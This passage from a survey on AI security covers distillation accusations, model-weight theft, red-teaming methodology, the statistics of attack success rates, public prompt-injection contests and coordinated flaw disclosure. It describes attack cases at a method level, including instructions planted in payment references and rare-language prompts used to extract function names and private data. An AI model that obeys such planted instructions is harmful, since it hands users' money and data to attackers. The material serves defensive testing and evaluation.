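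Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accuses three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers used resellers who spread the traffic across many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

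| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording of politically sensitive answers | Metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, images | Metadata matching senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and the timing of product releases |

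Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic's post describes the types of evidence but doesn't include the logs, so outsiders can't check how Anthropic identified each company. Anthropic also competes with the three developers and uses the accusations in the same post to support US restrictions on chip exports.

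Anthropic's claims grew during the year. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic said in September that operators linked to Alibaba had made more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. Anthropic also said that Moonshot had passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as those of its Kimi model.

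Two days earlier, the NSA, CISA and FBI had published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names the same four companies as well as StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory supports Anthropic's general account, but some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

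Chinese officials have rejected the accusations. In July a White House adviser said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. The Chinese embassy in Washington called this "entirely unfounded", according to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*. Gokce (2026), in *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*, quotes the foreign ministry defending China's progress. In September the commerce ministry said the US government's charges had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Alibaba had not answered questions about an earlier accusation when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026).

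Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some independent researchers were also doubtful, citing a lack of evidence in the case of K3. Even if the campaigns took place as described, nobody outside the companies knows how much they contributed to the models. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* concedes this about Kimi, although it favours tougher US action.

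### Is distillation an attack or a breach of terms?

A model works normally while someone distills it, answering questions as it would for any paying customer. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic and the US agencies accept that the technique is legitimate in itself, and base much of their case on breaches of the developers' terms.

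American companies have done it too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train models at xAI. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* says many people have accused the US developers of training on others' data without permission.

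A Chinese opinion column, 虎嗅网's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), argues that Anthropic used the label "distillation attack" for three different complaints: breach of contract, fake accounts, and the forwarding of users' requests. The column harshly criticizes the political judgment of Chinese AI founders, but it also argues that Anthropic chose the label to encourage a US law against training on other models' output.

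The three complaints are distinct. Training a rival model on Claude's answers breaks Anthropic's terms even if the customer uses one account in their own name, and that is a commercial dispute. Opening thousands of false accounts and changing routes to avoid detection is deception, which a security team has to deal with whatever the answers are for. If Moonshot forwarded its customers' questions without telling them, it mainly harmed those customers. Anthropic also says that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's step-by-step reasoning. If a developer deliberately hides that reasoning, trying to reconstruct it is closer to an attack in the technical sense, because the aim is to make the model leak information.

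### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model itself, not an imitation. The thief can then run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals, and the developer can't take it back. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, published by the research organisation RAND, examines how to prevent this. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's company, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack. It also defines five security levels, each named for the strongest kind of attacker that a developer could probably stop.

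| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A security level describes the whole organisation, so the bank's supplier can't reach SL3, even with strong encryption, if one dishonest engineer can copy the file to a laptop. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers have sometimes kept weights on researchers' own machines, though the speaker expected this to become less common.

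Developers seldom say which level they have reached, so outsiders have to infer it from their policies. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard aimed at criminal groups and other non-state attackers. It excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable states, which puts the target slightly below SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended a RAND level for each dangerous capability, from SL2 for some kinds of help with weapons or cyberattacks to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These were the companies' own targets, and neither amounts to an independent finding that the defences work. (Legal duties to protect weights belong with the laws and standards described later.)

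*警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that the US company Fireworks AI discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was using its internal credentials, and at first found no sign of access to customers' models or datasets. On 24 October, intruders entered its development machines by exploiting a breach at a cloud supplier. In November, the company confirmed that the intruders had accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights. The attack appears to be linked to criminals who resell stolen access to language models, so the intruders may not have been looking for weights.

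An attacker who can't get the weights may still be able to steal the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to training methods and design know-how, and lists 44 ways to steal this knowledge. An employee can pass on some of it in a short conversation, which controls on file copying wouldn't prevent.

### Defences and what they cost

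Differential privacy is the main defence for training data that comes with a proof. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of every possible result by at most a fixed factor, written e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. The definition puts a limit on membership inference:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of the people or records in the training data, or about 2.7 times the false-positive rate. With ε = 8, that factor rises to nearly 3,000, so the formula gives no useful limit at the same false-positive rate. Many practical versions also allow a small extra probability of failure. The guarantee holds even if the attacker has stolen the model's weights.

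To make it harder to extract individual records from a model, developers limit how much each record can change the model and add random noise during training. The noise usually lowers accuracy and hides rare patterns most, which is a problem for a bank whose fraud cases are rare. The limit applies to each record separately, so a customer with 50 chats in the data has much weaker protection unless the bank counts all her chats as a single record.

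Output limits reduce how much each answer reveals. The bank can return a decision without a probability, and a developer can hide its model's reasoning or block long passages that match known books. Honest users also lose information, such as the model's confidence score. The US agencies go further and recommend subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected company would then unknowingly pay for worse answers.

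Query monitoring looks for patterns across accounts, because each request may look harmless on its own. The February campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account across 24,000 accounts, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts aimed at the same narrow ability, and for accounts that act together. This requires examining customers' traffic closely, and it can't catch a competitor who never sends a query. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have been buying logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts.

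Stricter identity checks make false accounts harder to open, but they also delay real customers. Anthropic tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the routes it says distillers exploited most, so honest students and researchers face some of the delay.

A developer can protect model weights by reducing the number of people who may copy the file and requiring two of them to approve each transfer. It can also cap the speed at which data leaves its network. A one-terabyte file would take about 93 days to leave through a connection limited to one megabit a second, while the same connection could carry roughly 20,000 words of the model's answers every second. The cap also slows engineers who have a good reason to move a model.

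Some processors can keep weights encrypted in memory while the model runs, so that even the machine's administrator can't read them. This is useful to developers who rent computers, but they have to trust the chip's maker, the model may run more slowly, and their engineers lose some of the access they use to find faults. Hardware protection also doesn't prevent distillation, because anyone with an account can still collect the model's answers and train another model on them.

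## How is an AI system tested, and what does a result prove?

Suppose the bank wants its assistant to make payments for customers, and hires a team to attack the system before launch. The job combines a penetration test of the ordinary software with red teaming of the AI system. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed account of such work at Microsoft, covering its AI red team's methods and five of its cases. The team dates from 2018 and had tested more than 100 products by October 2024.

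### Agreeing what to attack

The bank and the testers first agree in writing what the testers may attack, when and by what methods. Without the bank's permission, the test would be a break-in, but the bank can give permission only for its own systems. If the model runs on its developer's servers and the database on a cloud supplier's, the testers need those companies' consent too. The agreement also specifies who can stop the test and what happens to any real customer data the testers find. This stage matters more for agents, because a hijacked agent with internet access can attack outsiders, and some tests have harmed outsiders (see the section on sharing information). The testers therefore use a copy of the assistant that contains only invented customers and can contact no outside server except the testers' own.

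Scoping can expose a weakness by itself, because someone has to list everything the assistant can reach. They might discover, for example, a tool for changing customers' addresses that a programmer added for a demonstration and forgot. Testers who didn't know about the tool might never try to use it.

The testers then write a threat model. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the harm an attack could do in practice and working back to the ways of causing it. The bank's worst case is money going to a stranger, so the testers choose two attackers who might manage that: the man who sends pennies with instructions in the payment reference, and a criminal group that has studied the underlying model. Without a threat model, they might spend a week on attacks that don't threaten the bank's money, such as getting the assistant to write rude poems. The model's abilities narrow the choice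 further. For instance, a small model may be unable to read encoded instructions, so Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it a waste to test it with attacks that depend on them.

The bank also has to decide how much to tell the testers. A real attacker could spend months working out how the filters behave, but the testers have two weeks, so the bank gives them the system prompt and the filters' design. If they still fail to break in, that is stronger evidence that the system is secure than if they had failed without this information.

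### Attacking the software, the model and the agent

The penetration test covers everything around the model, such as logins, databases and software libraries. One of Microsoft's cases was an AI application that processed videos with an outdated version of a common video library. A specially made file could cause the server to send requests to Microsoft's internal systems and return the results. The developers updated the library and cut it off from the network. Because the flaw was outside the model, prompting would not have revealed it. At the bank, a penetration test might show that one customer's login also opens another customer's records.

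Next, the testers attack the model on its own. This is quick, because a program can send thousands of prompts without setting up accounts and payments, and it exposes weaknesses that every application built on the model will share. It also shows which kinds of input the model is most vulnerable to. Microsoft's team tested a model that accepted text and images. The model usually refused harmful requests typed as text, but it often complied when the testers put similar instructions in an image. If the bank lets customers upload photographs of cheques, its testers need to try images as well as text.

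Testing the whole agent can find attacks that work even when every part appears to function properly. In one Microsoft operation, the testers used prompts in a language rare in training data to learn the names of an application's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. Testing the model alone would have shown only that it can write scripts, and a penetration test might have found that each function did its job. The bank's testers send pennies with instructions in the payment reference, ask about recent payments as a customer would, and check whether the assistant pays anyone. They may also find that a weakness in the model does no harm, for example because the payment software rejects any new payee that the customer hasn't approved.

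Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. They advise testers to try simple methods first because real attackers are more likely to use them.

### Scoring, repair and retest

To decide which attempts succeeded, the bank's testers can give one invented customer a balance that occurs nowhere else, such as £7,313.29, and search their own server's log for that number. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) used a similar marker in 950 runs of agents built on five models, and recorded how far it travelled through four stages: exposed, persisted, relayed and executed. Every model was exposed to the planted text, so all the differences in safety arose at later stages. If the bank scored only completed thefts, it would give the same mark to an assistant that ignored the instruction and to one that obeyed it but failed because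 an image didn't load, even though a small software change could make the second assistant leak the data.

Some results need judgement, such as whether an attacker got the assistant to mislead a customer. Testers often use another language model to judge the answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this works for simple questions, such as whether a text contains hate speech, but is less reliable in specialised fields like medicine and cybersecurity, where they used human experts.

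Scoring often reveals patterns that individual attacks don't, such as one payment tool accounting for most of the successes. Microsoft's red team only finds problems, and the product teams fix them. Whoever fixes a problem has to decide which cause to address. The bank's programmers could train the model to ignore instructions in payment references, or they could stop the assistant from paying anyone straight after it has read a reference, which would also stop attacks that the testers didn't think of.

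A retest shows whether the repair worked and what it broke. The testers repeat the old attacks, but they also need new ones made for the repaired system, since a filter can block the exact wording in the first test report and little else. They also need to test ordinary tasks, because a repair that stops attacks can make the system worse at its normal work, and a retest using only attacks would miss this. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), a study of training against prompt injections, found that one small model completed 40% of its ordinary tasks before training and only 15% or 16% after one common form of it.

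### What a success rate means

The attack success rate is either the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal or the share of attacked tasks in which at least one attempt does. The two rates can differ greatly. In Anthropic's published coding test of Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts against the model alone succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 tasks (32.5%).

Suppose the bank's testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance of 300 failures is

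(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The chance of seeing 300 clean attempts in a row falls to 5% when the true rate of successful attacks, p, is about 1%. A higher rate would produce a clean result less than one time in twenty, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that don't appear in a drug trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review such trials, warns that seeing no events doesn't prove a drug never causes them. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit after 300 clean attempts is about 1.5%.

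A rate of 1% may sound low, but the attacker can try again. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a system blocks all 300 attempts in a test, an attack could still succeed on up to about 1% of attempts, at 95% confidence. If each attempt costs an attacker a penny, £1 buys 100 attempts, and at that rate the chance of at least one success is nearly two in three. To lower the limit from 1% to one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

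If three of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the estimated success rate would be 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. But the bank would know that the attack works, and how it worked would matter more than the exact rate.

### Why the attempts are not independent

The calculation treats the 300 attempts as independent, but real attempts are often near-copies of each other. Suppose the testers wrote 30 attacks and ran each ten times. If the assistant always reacts to the same attack in the same way, they have only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit on the rate rises from 1% to about 10%. Language models usually vary their answers somewhat, so the results are equivalent to between 30 and 300 independent observations, but the testers can't tell how many from the total.

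Attacks also succeed more often on some tasks than on others, so an average success rate can be misleading. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time on half of the assistant's tasks and never on the other half. The average is 1%. If every task had that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Here, an attacker who picks one task at random and tries it 100 times has a 43% chance, and an attacker who knows which tasks are weak has an 87% chance.

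Attackers differ in skill too, and they learn from their failures. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results of a large public contest. Three hundred failed attempts by one of these people are much better evidence than 300 by a beginner, although both sets produce the same statistical limit.

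The limit also applies only to the kinds of attack in the test, because nobody can take a random sample of attacks that have not been invented yet. Three hundred failed attacks in English text don't show whether an instruction in a photograph would fail too. He and colleagues compared two ways of training the same 27-billion-parameter model to resist injections, one of them their own. Five kinds of prewritten attack had almost the same average success rate against both defences, 0.52% against the first and 0.48% against the second. The team then tested both defences on 40 tasks chosen for being vulnerable, using search programs that rewrote each injection up to about 250 times in response to the agent's reactions. The more effective program hijacked the agent on 12 tasks with the first defence and on two with the second, a difference that the prewritten attacks had not revealed.

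### The US government's hijacking tests

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent encounters hostile instructions while doing a job for a user. It reported that this version of Claude resisted known attacks much better than the previous one.

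Working with the UK's institute, the testers wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of user tasks in one workplace and measured them on tasks they had set aside, so an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks it was written for. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, so the testers had not needed detailed knowledge of the workplace they were attacking.

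A second experiment measured how repeating an attack affects its success rate. Its five hostile goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. Single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. This rise was much smaller than independent attempts would have produced, as with the repeated attacks on Opus 4.6.

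The averages also hid differences in harm. Attempts to make the model download and run a malicious program often worked and were serious, while attempts to steal files rarely worked but would have been very damaging. CAISI therefore recommends reporting results for each goal separately. The bank, for example, would want separate figures for unauthorised payments and leaked branch addresses. The model in these tests is now old, so the 81% figure is weak evidence about current models. The tests are more useful for showing how much a result can change, within one exercise and on one model, when attackers stop using last year's attacks.

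### The 2025 public contest

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules in a contest run by the security company Gray Swan. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated settings, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Contestants shared $171,800 in prizes. An AI judge scored entries immediately, and institute experts reviewed appeals.

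Contestants broke every model and caused every kind of violation. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. The paper defines these rates per user session, so they are higher than the share of all attempts that succeeded. Contestants chose their own targets, so the two groups of attacks weren't matched and the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the gap suggests that the bank should spend at least as much time testing payment references as customers' messages.

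The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. One attack per type of violation broke a model on 20% to 60% of the types. With ten attacks per type, the figure approached 100% for most models. Because these attacks had already worked, the result overstates what a newcomer would achieve in ten tries, but it describes quite well what anyone could do with a shared collection of attacks.

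Attacks that beat the more resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. This limits how much the bank would gain by using a second model to check the first, since one injection might fool both.

Dziemian and colleagues studied a later contest on the same platform, with 464 people, 13 models and about 272,000 attempts. This time, an attack usually counted only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user. All 13 models failed at least once, and attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a nearly constant rate throughout, so the contestants were not running out of ideas when the contest ended. The organisers switched off most models' step-by-step reasoning to make the comparison fairer, so the models were set up differently from how many customers will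 use them.

### When more successful attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers also use red teaming to collect attacks for training. The November 2026 study by He and colleagues, which Zorz summarised for Help Net Security, tested whether a large collection of attacks is also a thorough one. The researchers ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and the one introduced in *PISmith* (2026), on 560 practice tasks. Each tool trains a language model to write injections by rewarding it when one works. They kept every successful injection and used each tool's collection to train the target model to resist injections.

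They did this with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, and two training methods. In the first, the model imitates recordings of correct behaviour. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. The researchers then attacked each trained model on 40 new tasks, using three attack methods not used in training, and reported the most successful of the three.

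| Model | Training method | Attacks collected (RL-Hammer, PISmith) | Tasks hijacked after RL-Hammer training | Tasks hijacked after PISmith training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement | 4,282 and 7,132 | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 4,282 and 7,132 | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-8B | Reinforcement | 1,671 and 1,783 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B | Imitation | 1,671 and 1,783 | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

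PISmith found more attacks on both models, but its collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. This evidence is limited. With only 40 tasks, differences of one or two could easily be chance, and even a gap of eight is not conclusive. On Llama-8B, PISmith's collection was only 7% larger, so those two setups barely test the effect of size. On Qwen3-4B, where it was 67% larger, one method gave a stronger defence with PISmith's collection and the other with the other tool's collection. The rates also don't apply to tasks in general, because simple attacks had already hijacked an unprotected Qwen3-4B on all 40 tasks.

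He and colleagues think the tools find one trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and repeat it in new words. They built a third tool that earns an extra reward for a successful attack whose technique is not yet in the collection. It gathered the most attacks and also gave the best defence in every setup, with one to eight tasks hijacked, so a large collection apparently doesn't weaken the defence if it is varied. The explanation is partly a guess, because the researchers measured variety with an AI grader that they hadn't checked against human judgement, and they don't claim that lack of variety was the only cause.

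A supplier's claim that it "trained against 7,000 successful attacks" is weaker than it appears, so the bank should ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

### People, programs and AI attackers

Human testers are best at noticing what matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues rely on people to rank risks, design attacks that cross several parts of a system, and recognise kinds of harm that nobody has defined yet. People also outperformed automatic search when Nasr and colleagues compared the two in 2025. But human testers are slow and expensive, and the work can distress them because it may involve reading disturbing material all day.

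Automated tools repeat and vary attacks with little human effort. Microsoft's PyRIT, which anyone can download, contains collections of prompts, ways of disguising them, attack strategies and programs that score the answers. Microsoft turned to automation because it had too many products to test by hand. A tool can also run the same attack enough times to estimate how often it works, which would be tedious for a person.

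AI-driven red teams devise attacks themselves. *MUZZLE* (2026) describes one that found 44 distinct injections against web agents, three of which crossed from one application to another. OpenAI has trained an attacker called GPT-Red together with a group of defending models, so that each side has to keep up as the other improves. According to *PISmith*, OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 and reported several times fewer failures on its hardest direct-injection test than with the previous model. Since OpenAI built the attacker, the defender and presumably the test, an outside check would be valuable.

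Using AI to carry out test attacks has its own problems. Models with safety training often refuse to write injections, so He and colleagues used public versions with the refusals removed. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) warns that people who leave too much security work to AI risk inventing conclusions, misusing tools and wasting analysts' time. The attacks can also require a lot of computing. When He and colleagues calculated that running their two search programs on all 420 test tasks could take 209,160 agent runs for each defence, they used only 40 tasks instead.

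Who employs the testers matters as much as whether they are human. The table compares the usual arrangements.

| Testers | Access | Main costs | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Designs, logs and unreleased versions | Permanent staff | Employer sells the product and decides what to publish |
| Paid outside firm | Whatever the contract allows | Fees, and time spent learning the system | Wants the client to come back |
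| Government institute | Public models, and whatever developers agree to provide | Public money | Nothing to sell, but relies on developers' cooperation |
| Public contest | Usually a simulated setting and a chat window | Prizes, computing and judging | Tested companies may be sponsors |

An in-house team can find more in a week than an outsider who first has to work out how the product is built, and it can attack a system while changes are still easy to make. But its published results are weaker evidence, because the company chooses which ones to report. Microsoft, for example, selected the five cases that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, so a reader can't tell how typical they are. The bank would benefit from using its own staff during development and outsiders before launch.

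Independence is also a matter of degree. Gray Swan ran both contests with money from companies whose models were in them, and it supplies attack software that Anthropic uses in its own tests. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among Dziemian's co-authors. The organisers did take precautions, such as hiding the models' names from contestants, and the published results embarrass several sponsors. Contests are surprisingly cheap for what they produce. The 2025 prize money comes to less than $3 for each successful attack, though this leaves out staff, computing and judging. (How outside researchers get access, and what companies pay them for individual flaws, belongs to the next section.)

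### Is red teaming good evidence of security?

Companies and regulators often cite red teaming as a reason to trust a system. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed cases from industry and the research literature and found no agreement on what the term covers or what role red teaming should have in regulation. The researchers accept that it is useful, but say that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little to improve security.

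The bank could easily set up a test that looks convincing but proves little. It could take an attack from 2023, reword it 300 times, run each version once on a model already trained to resist that attack, count only completed thefts, and truthfully announce that no attack succeeded.

Even honestly reported success rates can mislead when people compare them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims about which system is safer rest on success rates that measure different things, or measure them badly. In the later Gray Swan contest, contestants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded with 8,648. The success rate was therefore 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. If a company used the first method for its own product and the second for a rival's, its product would appear about four times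 as safe even if both performed equally.

People who defend red teaming as evidence generally concede that many tests are poor, and propose fixed protocols, adaptive attackers and published limits. These remedies conflict to some extent. If every tester uses the same attacks, the results are comparable, but developers soon train their models to resist those attacks. Inventing attacks for each system gives more realistic results, but a low success rate may then only mean that the testers did poorly. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* favours contests partly for this reason, since many people attack the same models in the same settings with whatever they can think of. A protocol for the bank could similarly fix the tasks, the testers' access, their time and the scoring, but let testers choose their own attacks.

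Stating a study's limits helps only if readers take them seriously. Dziemian and colleagues point out that each attack in their study had a single turn, and that contestants saw the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, which real attackers seldom do. They conclude that their results are an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. But a more skilled attacker with the same information could have succeeded more often, so agents may be more vulnerable than the results suggest. The strong results that He and colleagues report for a new defence need similar caution. Their search programs learned from the agent's reactions but had no information about how the defence worked, and attacks tailored to a defence have beaten many other defences that looked just as good.

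Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft don't claim to certify anything. They treat red teaming as separate from benchmarking, list standardisation among the open questions, and say that no system will ever be completely secure. They aim to make an attack cost more than it would gain. This suggests that the effort needed for the first successful attack is a more informative result than a success rate of zero. If two experts who know the design need three weeks to steal £50 from a bank's test account, the bank has learned something about which criminals would attempt the attack.

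The critics are right about broad claims such as "red-teamed and secure", but a narrow claim can meet their objections. The bank might report that four testers who knew the filters' design spent ten days trying to make a particular version of the assistant pay a stranger by putting text in payment references. It might add that they made 3,000 attempts with six techniques on 60 tasks, and that none succeeded. Another team could repeat that test or try a seventh technique. The claim would no longer cover the assistant if the developer updated the underlying model the following month, because nobody would have attacked the new model.

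Outsiders often cannot fully check even a narrow claim, because publishing the attacks would help criminals. Dziemian and colleagues released their testing software but only 95 of the successful attacks, all of which worked on an open model from Alibaba and on none of the closed models. Each developer received the attacks on its own models and on the open models, and the UK and US institutes received all the attacks. Anyone else can run the software with their own attacks, or ask the organisers to test a model on the full set.

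## How do security researchers report flaws in AI systems?

The organisers of the later Gray Swan contest could send developers the successful attacks directly, because they already worked with those companies. An independent researcher who finds an attack has to work out whom to tell, whether the company might sue her and when she can publish. For ordinary software, the security community settled most of these questions over several decades with coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes it later.

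### The procedure for ordinary software

Suppose a researcher notices that changing one digit in a web address on a bank's site opens another customer's records. She is the finder, and the company that makes the bank's website software is the vendor. She sends the vendor a private report explaining how to reproduce the flaw, which version has it and what an attacker could gain. The vendor's staff repeat her steps to confirm the flaw, judge how serious it is and write a fix. The flaw then receives a CVE number, and the vendor and the researcher publish their accounts around the time the update comes out. The bank installs the update and checks its logs for earlier intruders.

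Researchers who report a flaw usually agree to stay silent only for a limited time, so that a vendor can't keep the flaw secret by ignoring the report. The AI security company HiddenLayer, for example, gives vendors 60 days before it publishes and may add 30 in special circumstances, according to its *Responsible disclosure policy*. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, was published about five months after its discovery.

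Someone who finds a flaw may need help if the vendor doesn't answer, or if the same flaw affects many vendors' products. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has done this work since 1988. It receives reports, contacts the affected vendors, arranges for the flaw to stay confidential while they fix it, and then publishes an advisory. Its staff also wrote *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017), a manual for everyone involved in the process.

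A flaw's CVE number comes from the CVE programme, a voluntary international effort. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), authorised organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers and publish the records. There are more than 530 of these organisations, and many are vendors that number flaws in their own products.

### Where AI strains the procedure

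AI makes nearly every step of reporting flaws harder, but some of the difficulties are not new. CERT/CC first drew up its list of hard cases for internet-connected devices, and later recognised that many of them also apply to AI systems.

Reported flaws are difficult to confirm because an attack may work only some of the time. Suppose an attack on the bank's assistant works on 5% of attempts and the developer's staff try it ten times. The chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, in which case the staff may well close the report. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) therefore recommends that a report on a model's outputs include statistics on how often the bad output appears.

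A developer checking a report also has to test the same system the finder used. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told the researchers that a useful report gives the model's version, the mode it was running in, and whether the finder reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

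Fixing a flaw is harder still, because there may be no patch that fully removes it. A reworded attack may get past new training or a new filter, so the developer can't say when the flaw is fixed, and the researcher who found it can't tell when her promise to keep it confidential should end. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong remedy for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, pointing out that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

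One flaw can also affect many companies, since attacks often transfer between models and many products share the same model. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI security incident team at CERT/CC's parent institute, says that people who find a flaw in one system usually don't check whether other vendors' products share it, and often report it to a single vendor. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass such reports to competitors. Finders therefore have to notify the other companies themselves, and Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that informing a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

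People often disagree about whether a behaviour is a flaw. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, whether written or implied. Using a bank's AI assistant to open another customer's records clearly qualifies. It is less clear which policy a customer violates by getting the assistant to write an insulting poem, or whether that policy concerns security. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a reporting process for "flaws", a wider category than vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues define flaws to include violations of safety policies and other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone intended harm.

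These disagreements also appear in vendors' disclosure policies. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 AI vendors and recorded why some excluded certain AI flaws. Eight vendors wanted a demonstrated effect on security, seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a model, five mentioned poor reproducibility, four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch the problem. Some of these are sensible reasons to give a report low priority, but a vendor that excludes flaws it can't patch may never hear about the attacks its customers most need to guard against in other ways.

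### CVE numbers for AI flaws

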